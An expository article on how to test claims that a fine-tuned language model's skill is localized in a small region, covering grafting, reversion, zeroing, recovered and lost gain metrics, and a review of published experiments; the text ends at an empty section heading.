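# Testing whether a fine-tuned skill is localized: removal, grafting, stability, transfer and causal mediation

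## What it means to say that a fine-tuned skill is localized

Fine-tuning trains a neural network further on a smaller, more specific body of data so that it gets better at a particular task, such as writing code or sorting film reviews into favorable and unfavorable ones. Skill localization is the attempt to find where in the network the new skill is located. *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. The idea is that a skill learned by adjusting hundreds of millions of numbers in the network might depend on only a few thousand of them. Researchers now claim that many skills in many models are localized, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

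### The parts of a network

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the architecture of modern language models. A transformer's calculation involves two kinds of numbers. Parameters (or weights) are the numbers that training sets, and they stay fixed afterward, whatever text the model is processing. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text on the way from input to output, so they differ from one input to the next.

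The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls what travels up the stack the "residual stream". Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Layers pass results to one another through the stream, which does no processing of its own.

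A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head takes information from the stream at one token and adds it to the stream at another. The feed-forward network, or MLP, works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the usual account, in which heads mostly route and combine information while feed-forward networks often transform it and retrieve facts.

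Fine-tuning directly changes only a model's parameters. It takes a base model with parameters θ_pre and produces a fine-tuned model with parameters θ_ft. The update is the difference between them, Δ = θ_ft − θ_pre. It has one entry for each parameter, which is zero if fine-tuning did not change that parameter.

A region is the part of the network in which someone says a skill is located. In the simplest case it is a set of parameters, which one can write as a mask γ, a list with a one for each parameter inside the region and a zero for each parameter outside. It can also be a set of attention heads or of token positions. The complement is everything that fine-tuning changed outside the region. (Parameters that fine-tuning never changed are not in the complement. The two models have those in common.)

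### A skill as a gain in score

We can't observe a skill directly in a network, so we define it through a metric, such as accuracy on a fixed set of addition problems, and score the base and fine-tuned models on it. If the base model gets 20% right and the fine-tuned model gets 90%, the skill gain is 70 percentage points, and the skill K is whatever produces that gain.

This deliberately leaves out abilities the model had before fine-tuning. To add two numbers, for example, the fine-tuned model also has to recognize digits and write out an answer, and it could already do both. A region may therefore hold the skill gain even if it is useless on its own.

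The definition also ties a skill to its metric. A model can use the same fact to complete a sentence, to pick an option from a list, or as a step in a longer inference, so there is more than one way to test whether it knows that fact. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) examines whether the same fact relies on different parameters in different tasks, so it looks for parameters separately for each pair of fact and task. For the same reason, a claim about where a skill is located should name its metric.

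### Parameters or activations

A skill might be localized in a model's parameters or in its activations, and the two are easy to confuse. "The skill is in head 7 of layer 12" could mean that the head's parameters changed in a way that produces the skill, or that the head's output, an activation, carries the information the skill depends on. Either can be true without the other. For example, if fine-tuning changes only a few parameters in layer 3, every head above layer 3 receives a different input, and many will compute different outputs even though their own parameters are unchanged.

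Panigrahi and colleagues preferred to locate skills in parameters because an activation depends on both the input and many parameters, which makes it awkward to use for locating a skill that covers a whole task. An argument for using activations is that the model computes with them when it does the task.

The choice makes a practical difference. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compared a mathematics-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 with its general-purpose counterpart. It ranked channels (single coordinates of a layer, with the weights attached to them) by how much their weights differed between the two models, and separately by how much their activations differed. The top 1% of the two lists had only 3.8% to 5.6% of their channels in common. That is more than the 1% expected by chance, but someone who looked for the skill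 by one method would have missed nearly all the channels the other picked out.

### The full claim

Written out, the claim is: *the skill K that fine-tuning gave model M is located in region R*.

In its strongest sense, saying that K is "located in" R means that the fine-tuned values inside R give the model K, that the complement does not also supply K, and that R holds this skill in particular rather than everything fine-tuning did. It also implies that R reflects how the model acquires K, so repeating the training would lead to the same R. R must also be small compared with the whole update, because any skill a network has learned is trivially located in the network as a whole.

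Published wording is often looser than this. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, went through 186 claims in 50 papers on the insides of models, and found that about half of them allow a stronger reading than the evidence supports. For fine-tuned skills, there are four weaker claims that readers can easily take for the full one:

1. *The update is sparse.* Example: fine-tuning changed 2% of the parameters and left the others exactly as they were.
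2. *The update can be compressed.* Example: a file of 131,072 numbers is enough to rebuild a change to a matrix with almost 17 million entries.
3. *Training R alone would be enough to learn K.* Example: with everything outside R frozen, a fresh training run reaches the same score.
4. *Intervening on R changes K.* Example: someone switches off two attention heads and the addition score drops.

All four can be true while the full claim is false. Imagine a model with 1,000 parameters, of which only two, *p* and *q*, matter here. Both are 0 in the base model. The model can both solve addition problems and convert dates between formats whenever *p* + *q* is greater than ½. Fine-tuning on a mixture of sums and dates raises both parameters to 1. (It raises them past the threshold because the training loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in its right answers, as many real losses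 do.) Suppose someone then claims that addition is located in *p*.

| *p* | *q* | How the model got there | Adds? | Converts dates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Base model, or fine-tuned model with both parameters set back | no | no |
| 1 | 1 | Fine-tuned model | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | Base model after training *p* alone | yes | yes |
| −5 | 1 | Fine-tuned model with *p* forced to −5 | no | no |
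| 0 | 1 | Fine-tuned model with *p* set back to its base value | yes | yes |

The weaker claims are all true of this model, but no region in it satisfies the full claim. Fine-tuning changed only two parameters in a thousand, and the same number, 1, describes both changes. Training *p* alone would have been enough, and setting *p* to −5 ruins the model's addition. But restoring *p* to its value before fine-tuning leaves addition intact, because *q* still has its fine-tuned value. The same is true of *q*. Restoring both removes addition, but it also removes date conversion, so the pair is the location of everything this model learned, not of addition in particular.

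### The weaker claims in real models

Sparsity is useful because it narrows the search. If an update changed only 2% of the parameters, the whole skill gain must come from that 2%. But so must every other effect of the training run, wanted or not. This also applies to the sparse updates that researchers have reported from reinforcement learning. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly cautions that a sparse mask does not by itself establish that a model contains causally independent modules.

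A fine-tuning update can be compressed without being localized. The most common compressed form of fine-tuning, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), writes the change to a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the thin matrices hold 131,072 numbers in total, under 1% of the 16.8 million entries in the large one, but their product can change every one of those entries.

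Training R alone is a weak test of localization because so many regions pass it. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) trained a small random subset of a model's parameters, froze the rest, and performed on a par with standard parameter-efficient methods. On OPT-13b, which has 13 billion parameters, training 0.001% of them with an unusually large learning rate came within 2% of training a hundred times as many. If a random region can learn the task, R's ability to learn it is no reason to think that ordinary fine-tuning put the skill there.

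Researchers rely on the fourth claim more than on the others. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) lists many studies that check a proposed location by editing the model there and observing a change in its behavior. It points out that a successful edit does not show that this was the necessary or best place to edit.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit to part of a model is evidence that a behavior is localized there. They used an existing method to pick 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B as the location of truthfulness. The method trains a small classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, selects the heads whose classifiers do best, and adds a fixed vector to those heads' outputs. This made the model's answers much more truthful and informative than the same kind of edit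 at random sets of 16 heads. Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at a given set of heads, using a small amount of training confined to those heads. The best edit at the chosen 16 worked about as well as training across all the heads, but the best edit at random sets of 16 often did too. They also edited 24 randomly drawn heads one at a time, and 5 of these edits matched training across all the heads, though the classifiers had not done well on any of those 5 heads.

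So the first comparison had mostly measured how well one kind of edit suited the heads the method had picked. Those heads did keep a slight advantage when the model was scored on multiple-choice questions rather than on answers it wrote itself, which is another reason to name the metric.

Removing R can even improve K. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, looked for sets of at most three heads whose removal makes a model better at a task, and found one for each of four tasks in each of three small models. Removing one such set raised SmolLM3's arithmetic score from 70.4% to 83.5% on questions not used in the search. If "intervening on R changes K" were enough to show that K is localized in R, arithmetic would count as localized in heads whose removal improves it.

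### What depends on the claim

People want to know where a skill is mostly because they want to do something about it.

The most obvious use for localizing a skill is to remove something dangerous that a model learned in fine-tuning while keeping the rest. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) notes that methods for editing facts, for unlearning and for safety training already confine their changes to localized parameters. But it also notes that the same weights tend to serve several features at once, so a change confined to the right weights still affects other abilities.

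Moving a skill into another model requires a region that is sufficient to produce the skill there. Removing a region can disable a skill even if the region doesn't meet this requirement. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that switching off as few as five attention heads could cut performance on a task by up to 60% while leaving unrelated tasks intact, but it describes those heads as "necessary, but not sufficient".

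A developer can rely on monitoring R to detect K only if the model cannot do K without R. If changes entirely outside R can produce the same behavior, as Wang and Veitch found for truthfulness, a monitor on R will miss them.

Then there is combining, where someone adds the updates from two fine-tuned models to one base model in the hope of getting both skills. If the skills sit in separate regions, the sum can keep both sets of values intact. Where the regions overlap, the shared parameters end up at values that neither training run arrived at. (Separate regions are not a guarantee either, since all the layers work on the same residual stream.)

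These uses all tend to involve a model that has changed since someone found the region. Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* that developers rarely deploy the exact weights that were used to locate a skill. They round the weights to save memory, prune them, or fine-tune again. Anyone who then acts on the old region assumes it is still the right one.

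### The standards

The full claim is a bundle, and no single experiment tests all of it. Barez and colleagues ask of any proposed mechanism whether it is necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether the finding is stable. For a fine-tuned skill, the corresponding standards are these:

- Removal without side effects answers whether the fine-tuned model loses K, and little besides K, when the region goes back to its base values.
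- Grafting answers whether the base model gains K when it receives the fine-tuned values of the region and nothing else.
- Stability and transfer answer whether a repeated training run would pick out the same region, and whether the located piece still carries the skill in another prompt, dataset or model.
- Mediation answers whether the region produces K by way of the activations that the claim names, or by some other path.

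## Grafting: does the region give the base model the skill?

A graft is the base model with the parameters inside the region set to their fine-tuned values, or θ_pre + γ⊙Δ. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the mask γ cancels the update Δ outside the region. If the region is enough to produce the skill, the graft should do the task about as well as the fine-tuned model, with no further training.

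The measure of this is recovered gain:

S = (P_graft − P_base) / (P_ft − P_base)

The three P's are the scores of the graft, the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same task. S is 0 if the graft scores the same as the base model and 1 (or 100%) if it matches the fine-tuned model. It can go below 0 if the graft makes the base model worse, or above 1 if the graft beats the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning barely improved the score, the denominator is close to zero and S is mostly noise. S means little without the size of the region, because grafting the whole update reproduces the fine-tuned model and so always gives an S of 1.

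A region with a high S may not be the only one that can supply the skill. In the toy model above, grafting either *p* or *q* alone gives S = 1 for addition.

*Beyond Learning* (2026), which moves modules between two versions of the language model Phi, calls the same fraction "recovery". The meaning of "graft" varies more. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses it to mean moving a whole update onto a later checkpoint of the same model, while in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) it means using fine-tuned values only at chosen token positions.

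### The original experiments

Panigrahi and colleagues devised the grafting test. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with roughly 100 million parameters, on 13 classification tasks, using either 64 or 4,096 training examples per class. For each task, they looked for a small region whose fine-tuned parameters, when grafted into the base model, would let it do the task.

The obvious candidates are the parameters that moved furthest in fine-tuning. Small regions picked this way made poor grafts, so Panigrahi and colleagues used them only as a starting point for a search:

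1. Rank the parameters by how far they moved, |θ_ft − θ_pre|, and put the top 0.001% in a starting mask, γ_base.
2. Give every parameter an adjustable number *u*, and pass it through the sigmoid function σ, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The mask is γ = γ_base⊙(1 − σ(*u*)) + (1 − γ_base)⊙σ(*u*). Where σ(*u*) is near 0, the starting mask stands. Where it is near 1, the entry flips.
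3. Set every σ(*u*) close to 0, build the graft, and compute its loss on labeled examples of the task.
4. Adjust *u* by gradient descent to lower that loss, leaving θ_pre and θ_ft alone. Stop after 100 steps, so that the mask stays close to where it started and therefore small.

Parameter *i* of the graft has the value θ_pre,i + γ_i Δ_i, so the loss L changes with the mask at the rate ∂L/∂γ_i = Δ_i · ∂L/∂θ_i. The search adds parameters whose move to their fine-tuned values would lower the loss, and is most likely to add those that would lower it most. A large change during fine-tuning therefore gives a parameter no advantage if the change doesn't affect the task.

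The finished regions held at most 0.01% of the parameters, fewer than 8,500. With 4,096 examples per class, the grafts kept over 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task reported. Average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3% to 80.9% on sentence-pair tasks. With 64 examples per class, the grafts kept slightly less than 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on three of the 13 tasks. Training on up to 50,000 examples per class required larger regions, with 0.03% of the parameters.

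### 95% of the accuracy is not 95% of the gain

The share of fine-tuned accuracy that a graft keeps includes whatever the base model could already do. If the base model scores 76% and the fine-tuned model scores 80%, the base model has 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy with nothing grafted onto it, but its S is 0.

Let *r* be the graft's score and *b* the base model's score, each as a share of the fine-tuned score. The share of the fine-tuning gain that the graft recovers is then S = 1 − (1 − *r*)/(1 − *b*). A graft that keeps 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy has recovered 90% of the gain if the base model started at half the fine-tuned score, but only 50% if it started at nine-tenths.

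Panigrahi and colleagues do not list the base model's scores. In their place, the table below uses the scores of grafts at random regions of the same size, which the paper gives for four tasks. These are probably close to the base model's scores, since grafts at random regions a hundred times larger scored at most two points higher. The tasks are to identify the sentiment of a film review (SST-2), the topic of a news item (AGNews), whether a passage answers a question (QNLI), and whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP).

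| Task | Random graft (stand-in for base) | Graft | Fine-tuned | Share of score kept | Recovered gain S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.8 | 92.4 | 92.3 | 100% | about 100% |
| AGNews | 65.8 | 91.1 | 92.7 | 98% | 94% |
| QNLI | 50.7 | 84.7 | 88.0 | 96% | 91% |
| QQP (F1 score) | 51.6 | 76.3 | 79.6 | 96% | 88% |

The main result holds fairly well when expressed as S. Grafting 0.01% of the parameters recovers most of what fine-tuning added, though on QQP it misses an eighth of that gain. Grafting 1% closes some of the gap, raising S to 96% on QNLI and 97% on QQP.

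### Where the grafts failed

All of those models were trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). AdamW, the more usual optimizer for language models, adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned with AdamW on a single task, they found no small region that worked well as a graft. They found such regions again when they added a penalty on the total distance the parameters moved, ‖θ_ft − θ_pre‖₁.

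The two optimizers reach similar accuracy on these tasks, so a model's accuracy on a task doesn't show whether a few thousand of its parameters are enough for it. We also can't assume from the headline result that a model trained with AdamW and no such penalty has a small region that is enough for the task.

GPT-2 small, which generates text from left to right, needed regions containing 0.05% of its parameters, five times the share RoBERTa needed. Even then, the grafts for three of its 12 tasks kept only 93% to 95% of the fine-tuned score.

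### Eight tasks in one update

Panigrahi and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on eight datasets at once and fitted a separate mask for each, starting from an empty mask. They then grafted one task's region at a time and measured the recovered gain on all eight tasks, which gives an eight-by-eight matrix.

Each region helped its own task and a few related ones. The regions for SST-2 and for a dataset of customer reviews helped each other's tasks, as did those for SNLI and MNLI, two datasets about whether one sentence follows from another. The region for MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, helped with QQP, but the QQP region did not help with MRPC. AdamW gave similar results here without any penalty on movement. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that having to do well on many tasks together pushes a model to keep its skills separate.

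Each mask came from a search on its own task's labels, so we would expect its graft to do best on that task even if the skills were thoroughly mixed. The matrix therefore does not establish that the eight skills are in eight different places.

Grafting unions of regions gives stronger evidence, because no search had optimized the regions to work together. When Panigrahi and colleagues grafted the union of the regions for a group of tasks, the model kept about 70% of the gain on those tasks and related ones, and much less on the rest. Ten more gradient steps on the combined mask raised the 70% to about 80%. If each region worked only when its own few thousand parameters were precisely balanced against each other, adding several other regions should have removed more of the gain.

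### Does fitting the mask create the skill?

There are about 2^125,000 ways to choose 8,500 parameters out of 85 million. Searching that many grafts for one that does the task is a kind of training. So a successful graft's skill might come from the search, in which case the graft is little evidence of where fine-tuning put the skill.

A trained mask can make a network perform well on a task even when the network's weights were never fine-tuned, so there was no fine-tuned skill for the mask to find. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) froze networks at their random starting weights and trained only a mask that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) describes later work in which such masks performed competitively with ordinary training. *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues,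 2020) did the same with the pretrained weights of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and got results comparable to fine-tuning on eleven language tasks.

Fitting a grafting mask doesn't train any parameter values. It only chooses whether each parameter keeps its value from the base model or takes its value from the fine-tuned one. The masks of Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, can set a weight to zero.

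This narrows the search a great deal, but I don't think it disposes of the objection.

Even a useless update changes each parameter slightly, and about half of those changes will happen to lower the loss. A search could select those changes and ignore the rest.

Some of Panigrahi and colleagues' results favor the view that the mask search finds an existing skill rather than building one. The grafts gave the same answer as the fine-tuned model on 95% of SST-2 test examples and 89% of QNLI ones. If the two models made their mistakes independently, the figures would be about 86% and 76%. This is only mild evidence, because separately trained models also tend to get the same hard examples wrong. In another experiment, they fitted a mask at one checkpoint partway through training, using the model's own answers as targets instead of the true labels, and then used that mask to graft from all the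 other checkpoints. The grafts' accuracy followed the full model's as training went on, then leveled off earlier. The mask therefore worked with parameter values that were not used in the search, although they came from the same training run.

The grafts also behaved differently from the fine-tuned models they came from. The fine-tuned QNLI model was overconfident, with an average gap of 10.2 points between its confidence and its accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the graft. On SNLI, which neither had trained on, the graft scored 80.1% and the fine-tuned model 62.1%. Panigrahi and colleagues take this as a sign that the graft has the core of the skill without the quirks of one dataset. The same results would also appear if the search had assembled a somewhat different skill.

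Three controls would help to settle the matter.

One control is to fit a mask, using QNLI labels, to the update from a model fine-tuned on AGNews. If the graft can then do QNLI, the search built the skill. An update with its entries shuffled would serve the same purpose. Panigrahi and colleagues report neither test. The closest evidence is the AdamW failure, where the same search fell short on an update that did contain the skill. So the search can't make a skill out of just any update, but the reason may only be that the changes AdamW made to a few thousand parameters add up to too little.

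Grafting random masks of equal size barely improved RoBERTa, which shows that the choice of parameters matters. But fine-tuning also changes the parameters in a random region far less than those in a region whose selection started from the most-changed parameters, and a graft can fail simply because it changes the model too little.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, deleted a random share *p* of the update and multiplied what remained by 1/(1 − *p*). A layer's output is a sum of many weights times inputs, so this rescaling preserves the update's expected effect on that sum. Rescaled models kept their performance after losing 90% of the update, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, after losing 99%. Deleting even 30% or 40% did noticeable harm when the remainder was not rescaled. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale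 Models* (2024) gives a related argument for why the loss hardly changes.

If a rescaled random 1% of an update is enough for a skill, it is hard to maintain that the skill sits in some particular 1%. A fair random control should therefore match the chosen region in total movement as well as in size. (Movement isn't everything, since the largest movers alone made worse grafts than the fitted regions did.)

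Panigrahi and colleagues tested their grafts on held-out examples, where a model with so few changed parameters did only about one point worse than on training examples. This rules out memorized labels as the explanation, but choosing the mask could still have built the skill, because a skill built by selection can also carry over to new examples. For example, Nguyen and colleagues improved a model's arithmetic by switching off attention heads. Their search trained no weights and compared only 175 sets of heads on 2,000 problems, yet the winning set's gain carried over to 1,000 others.

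The first control is the most worth running because, without it, a high S shows only that the fine-tuned values in a region can produce the skill in the base model, not that the fine-tuned model relies on them.

### Retraining a region is a different test

Grafting tests whether the values that ordinary fine-tuning left in a region are enough to give the base model the skill, whereas retraining the region from its base values, with everything else frozen, tests only whether the region can learn the skill.

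Bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output) can learn a task, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't put the skill in them. Training only RoBERTa's biases gives 87.8% on QNLI, against 88.0% for training all its parameters. But when Panigrahi and colleagues grafted only the biases from an ordinary fine-tuned model onto the base model, the grafted model performed poorly.

Retraining the fitted regions gave 87.4% accuracy on QNLI, compared with 84.7% for the graft, but 66.4% on SNLI, compared with the graft's 80.1%. The same 0.01% of the parameters had learned something different when retrained.

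Random regions can also pass the retraining test. *SliceFine* (2025) gives more examples in models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) bases a fine-tuning method on randomly chosen parameters.

Retraining can still be useful in its own right. Panigrahi and colleagues trained one model on QNLI, AGNews and SST-2 in turn, each time updating only the parameters in the new task's region that no earlier task had used. Grafting the QNLI region after all three tasks gave 86.5% on QNLI, compared with 67.5% after ordinary sequential training.

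### Regions of one percent

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, simplified the search. They dropped the starting mask from the formula, so that γ = σ(*u*), and added a penalty on the size of the mask to the loss:

loss(θ_pre + σ(*u*)⊙Δ) + λ‖σ(*u*)‖₁

A larger λ gives a smaller region. At the end, they rounded each entry to zero or one. They chose regions containing about 1% of the parameters, a hundred times as large as those of Panigrahi and colleagues.

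On 12 language tasks with RoBERTa, the grafts averaged 80.4%, against 81.1% for the fine-tuned models. On eight image tasks with the vision model CLIP, they averaged 89.5% against 90.5%. He and colleagues report that the language grafts recover 99% of performance, which is again a share of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. On QNLI, a yes-or-no task where guessing scores about 50%, a graft scored 75.1% and a fine-tuned model 76.4%. Measured from the 50% baseline, these scores give an S of about 95%.

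The difference between the share of accuracy and the share of the skill gain that a graft recovers matters more for GPT2-XL, the largest model He et al. tested. They fitted the masks on different datasets from the ones used for scoring, which is a stricter held-out test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the graft scored 26.4% and the fine-tuned model 27.3%, so the graft reached 97% of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. But MMLU has four options per question, so guessing alone scores 25%. If the base model was guessing, fine-tuning added only 2.3 points, and the graft recovered about 61% of that gain (S). He et al. had tried dozens of fine-tuned versions of GPT2-XL and found that most were not noticeably better than the base model at their own task, which leaves little for a graft to recover.

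They also put the regions for all 12 language tasks onto one base model, averaging the values wherever regions overlapped. Most pairs of regions shared under 5% of their combined parameters. Even so, combining the regions lowered average accuracy from 80.4% for the separate grafts to 75.9%, and accuracy on TREC, where the task is to sort questions by type, from 91.8% to 78.2%. These regions came from 12 separately trained models, whereas those that Panigrahi and colleagues combined all came from one training run.

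### Larger models

Recent grafting work on larger models tends to move whole layers. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, each containing a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, and a version trained to reason. They ran the base and reasoning versions on the same 87 mathematics problems and measured how similar each layer's activations were to those elsewhere in the model. They then picked the run of neighboring layers where these similarities differed most between the two versions.

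This method does not use graft performance, so it avoids the worry about fitted masks. The regions are much bigger, though, at 15% to 35% of a model's layers.

Copying those layers from the reasoning version into the instruction-following one raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 points on the 87 problems, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two sets of competition problems. Grafts of the same width outside the region lowered accuracy on average. On 413 other problems not used to choose the layers, five of the six models improved by 0.7 to 3.6 points, and one got worse by a point.

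The grafted models wrote longer solutions on average, and this alone might explain their gains. When Lee and colleagues forced ungrafted models to keep writing, this beat the graft for two models on the 87 problems, but it did not consistently reproduce the gains. Some grafts also solved competition problems that neither of the two original models could solve, so a graft can differ from its source even without a fitted mask.

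Recovered gain is hard to apply to these experiments. On the 413 problems, two of the reasoning models scored below the models that received their layers, which makes the denominator of S negative. The receiving model also wasn't the one that reasoning training had started from. *Selective Transfer of RL Updates for Visual Reasoning* (2026) sets out the problem for reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a model by rewarding good outputs. Let V be the receiving model, B the checkpoint where RL began, and R the result. Then

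R − V = (B − V) + (R − B)

RL changed only the second term. The first is a difference that existed before RL started, and copying layers from R into V transfers both. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that models keep reasoning gains when their middle and late layers come from an RL-trained model. Those gains may partly come from differences that existed before RL whenever the receiving model isn't the RL model's starting point.

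Lee and colleagues' test of a medical model comes closer to the definition of a graft, because the receiving model was the medical model's direct parent, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. Moving six of the medical model's 32 layers into the parent raised the parent's score on medical exam questions from 63.2% to 69.6%. The medical model itself scored 73.0%, so S is about 66%. The 95% interval on the improvement runs from 3.7 to 9.2 points, so S could be from 38% to 94% if we treat the gap between the two models as exact.

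They also grafted layers from successive stages of reasoning training into the base model of OLMo 3 7B, whose developers publish its intermediate checkpoints. On the 87 problems, the improvement reached 14.6 points with layers from step 20,000, then fell to 6.9 and 8.0 points with layers from the last two stages, although the full model's accuracy on competition problems was still rising over the later part of training. The layers from these later stages may depend more on changes elsewhere in the network, which a graft does not copy.

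## Removal: does the fine-tuned model lose this skill and little else?

Reversion is the opposite of grafting. It takes the fine-tuned model and resets only the parameters inside the region to their base values, which gives θ_pre + (1−γ)⊙Δ. If the fine-tuned model depends on the region for the skill, its score should fall toward the base model's.

The measure of this is lost gain:

N = (P_ft − P_reverted) / (P_ft − P_base)

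N is 0 if reversion leaves the score unchanged, 1 (or 100%) if the score falls to the base model's, and negative if the score rises. It can exceed 1 because a reverted model combines base and fine-tuned values that never occurred together in training, and the combination may do worse than either model.

In the toy model from the first section, reverting both *p* and *q* gives N = 1 for addition, but also for date conversion. So for the full claim to hold, N must be high for the target skill and the model must keep its other abilities.

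### Points lost and gain lost

In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) fine-tuned the last six layers of the vision model CLIP on four image-classification tasks, and repeated one task with a smaller version of CLIP. They then reverted one type of parameter at a time across all six layers. The table shows results for the feed-forward parameters and the value-output parameters, which determine what information an attention head passes from one token to another. The values of N are calculated from the accuracies they report.

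| Task | Base | Fine-tuned | Points lost, feed-forward | N, feed-forward | Points lost, value-output | N, value-output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 13.6 | 98.5 | 1.4 | 2% | 0.0 | 0% |
| Satellite images | 47.0 | 97.7 | 2.4 | 5% | 1.0 | 2% |
| Flowers | 78.7 | 99.0 | 5.0 | 24% | 1.5 | 7% |
| Aircraft | 31.1 | 74.3 | 12.7 | 29% | 6.1 | 14% |
| Flowers, smaller model | 69.7 | 97.4 | 12.4 | 45% | 3.0 | 11% |

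Reverting the feed-forward parameters lowers the score by about 12 points both on aircraft and on flowers with the smaller model. But fine-tuning had added 43 points on aircraft and only 28 on flowers, so reverting removes a much larger share of the gain on flowers.

None of these values of N is near 1, even though each region covers every parameter of its type that fine-tuning changed. (A low N doesn't show that the region is idle, since the rest of the update may cover for it.)

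A model can also get worse at a task without its accuracy falling. On the charts, reverting the value-output parameters left accuracy unchanged at 98.46%, but the average margin (the score of the correct class minus the highest score of a wrong one) fell from 7.6 to 6.1. N is therefore worth computing on a continuous measure such as the margin, as well as on accuracy.

### Four ways to remove a region

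Much of the literature removes parts of a network by other means than reversion, and the results are not interchangeable.

| Removal | What it does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion | Sets the region's parameters to their base values | How the fine-tuned model does without the changes fine-tuning made here |
| Zeroing | Sets parameters or activations to zero | How it does without this part of the network |
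| Mean replacement | Replaces an activation with its average over many inputs | How it does if this part gives the same output whatever the input |
| Subspace erasure | Deletes the directions in a layer's activations that carry some quantity | How it does if later layers can't read that quantity from this layer |

We can't infer from reversion what would have happened if the region had been frozen throughout training. The other parameters would then have adapted to its base values, and the model might well have learned the skill elsewhere.

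Mean replacement swaps a part's output for its average over a set of inputs. Later layers still receive inputs of roughly the usual size, but the output no longer carries information specific to the current input. The result depends on which inputs are averaged. For example, averaging over addition problems preserves the information that the input is an addition problem, while averaging over ordinary text removes it.

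In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) replaced 53 to 92 of the 9,216 activations that a classifier used to tell AI-written text from human text with their mean values. The classifier's accuracy stayed largely intact. They also replaced the values of those activations on a human text with their values on an AI-written one. This changed the classifier's output only 1% to 8% of the time, but that was 10 to 16 times as often as with random sets of the same size. So activations can measurably influence the output even if the classifier can do without them.

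### What zeroing takes away

A fine-tuned weight equals w_pre + δ, where w_pre is its value in the base model and δ is the change made by fine-tuning. Reverting the weight removes only δ, while zeroing it also removes w_pre, and with it whatever the weight did in the base model.

Zeroing weights usually changes them far more than reverting them to their values before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning tends to make small changes to large weights. In Liao and colleagues' chart experiment, fine-tuning changed the value-output matrices by an average of about 1% of their original size, so zeroing those matrices would change them roughly a hundred times as much as reverting them.

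Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's addition score from 20% to 90%, and the region includes weights that the base model already used to recognize digits. Zeroing the region could take addition to 0%. Putting that score in the formula for N gives 90/70, or 129%, and other tasks that involve digits would suffer too. The same would happen even if fine-tuning had changed no weights in the region, although Δ would then be zero there, reversion would change nothing, and N would be 0. In that case, zeroing detects an ability that addition needs but that the model already had before fine-tuning.

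The same problem affects how researchers choose a region. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) ranked the feed-forward weights of three instruction-tuned models by |θ_j · ∂L/∂θ_j|, which estimates how much the loss L would change if weight θ_j became zero. They then zeroed the top 1.024% for each of ten abilities. The corresponding score for finding what fine-tuning added would be |Δ_j · ∂L/∂θ_j|, where Δ_j is the change in the weight. A large weight that fine-tuning barely moved can rank near the top by the first score and near the bottom by the second. Zeroing suits Kim and colleagues' purpose because they wanted to know which abilities a benchmark draws on, wherever the model got them.

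Deleting a direction from a weight matrix raises the same difficulty, even if the direction comes from the update. Liao and colleagues deleted directions chosen from each attention head's update. In the chart model, this removed on average 28 times as much as fine-tuning had contributed along those directions.

Zeroing part of a network can also put it in a state unlike any that occurred in training, so the damage may come from that unfamiliar state rather than from the loss of the part. This doesn't always matter much. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) zeroed weights in five models with about a billion parameters each, and found similar patterns of damage when they set the weights to their average value instead.

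### Why deleting one direction is not enough

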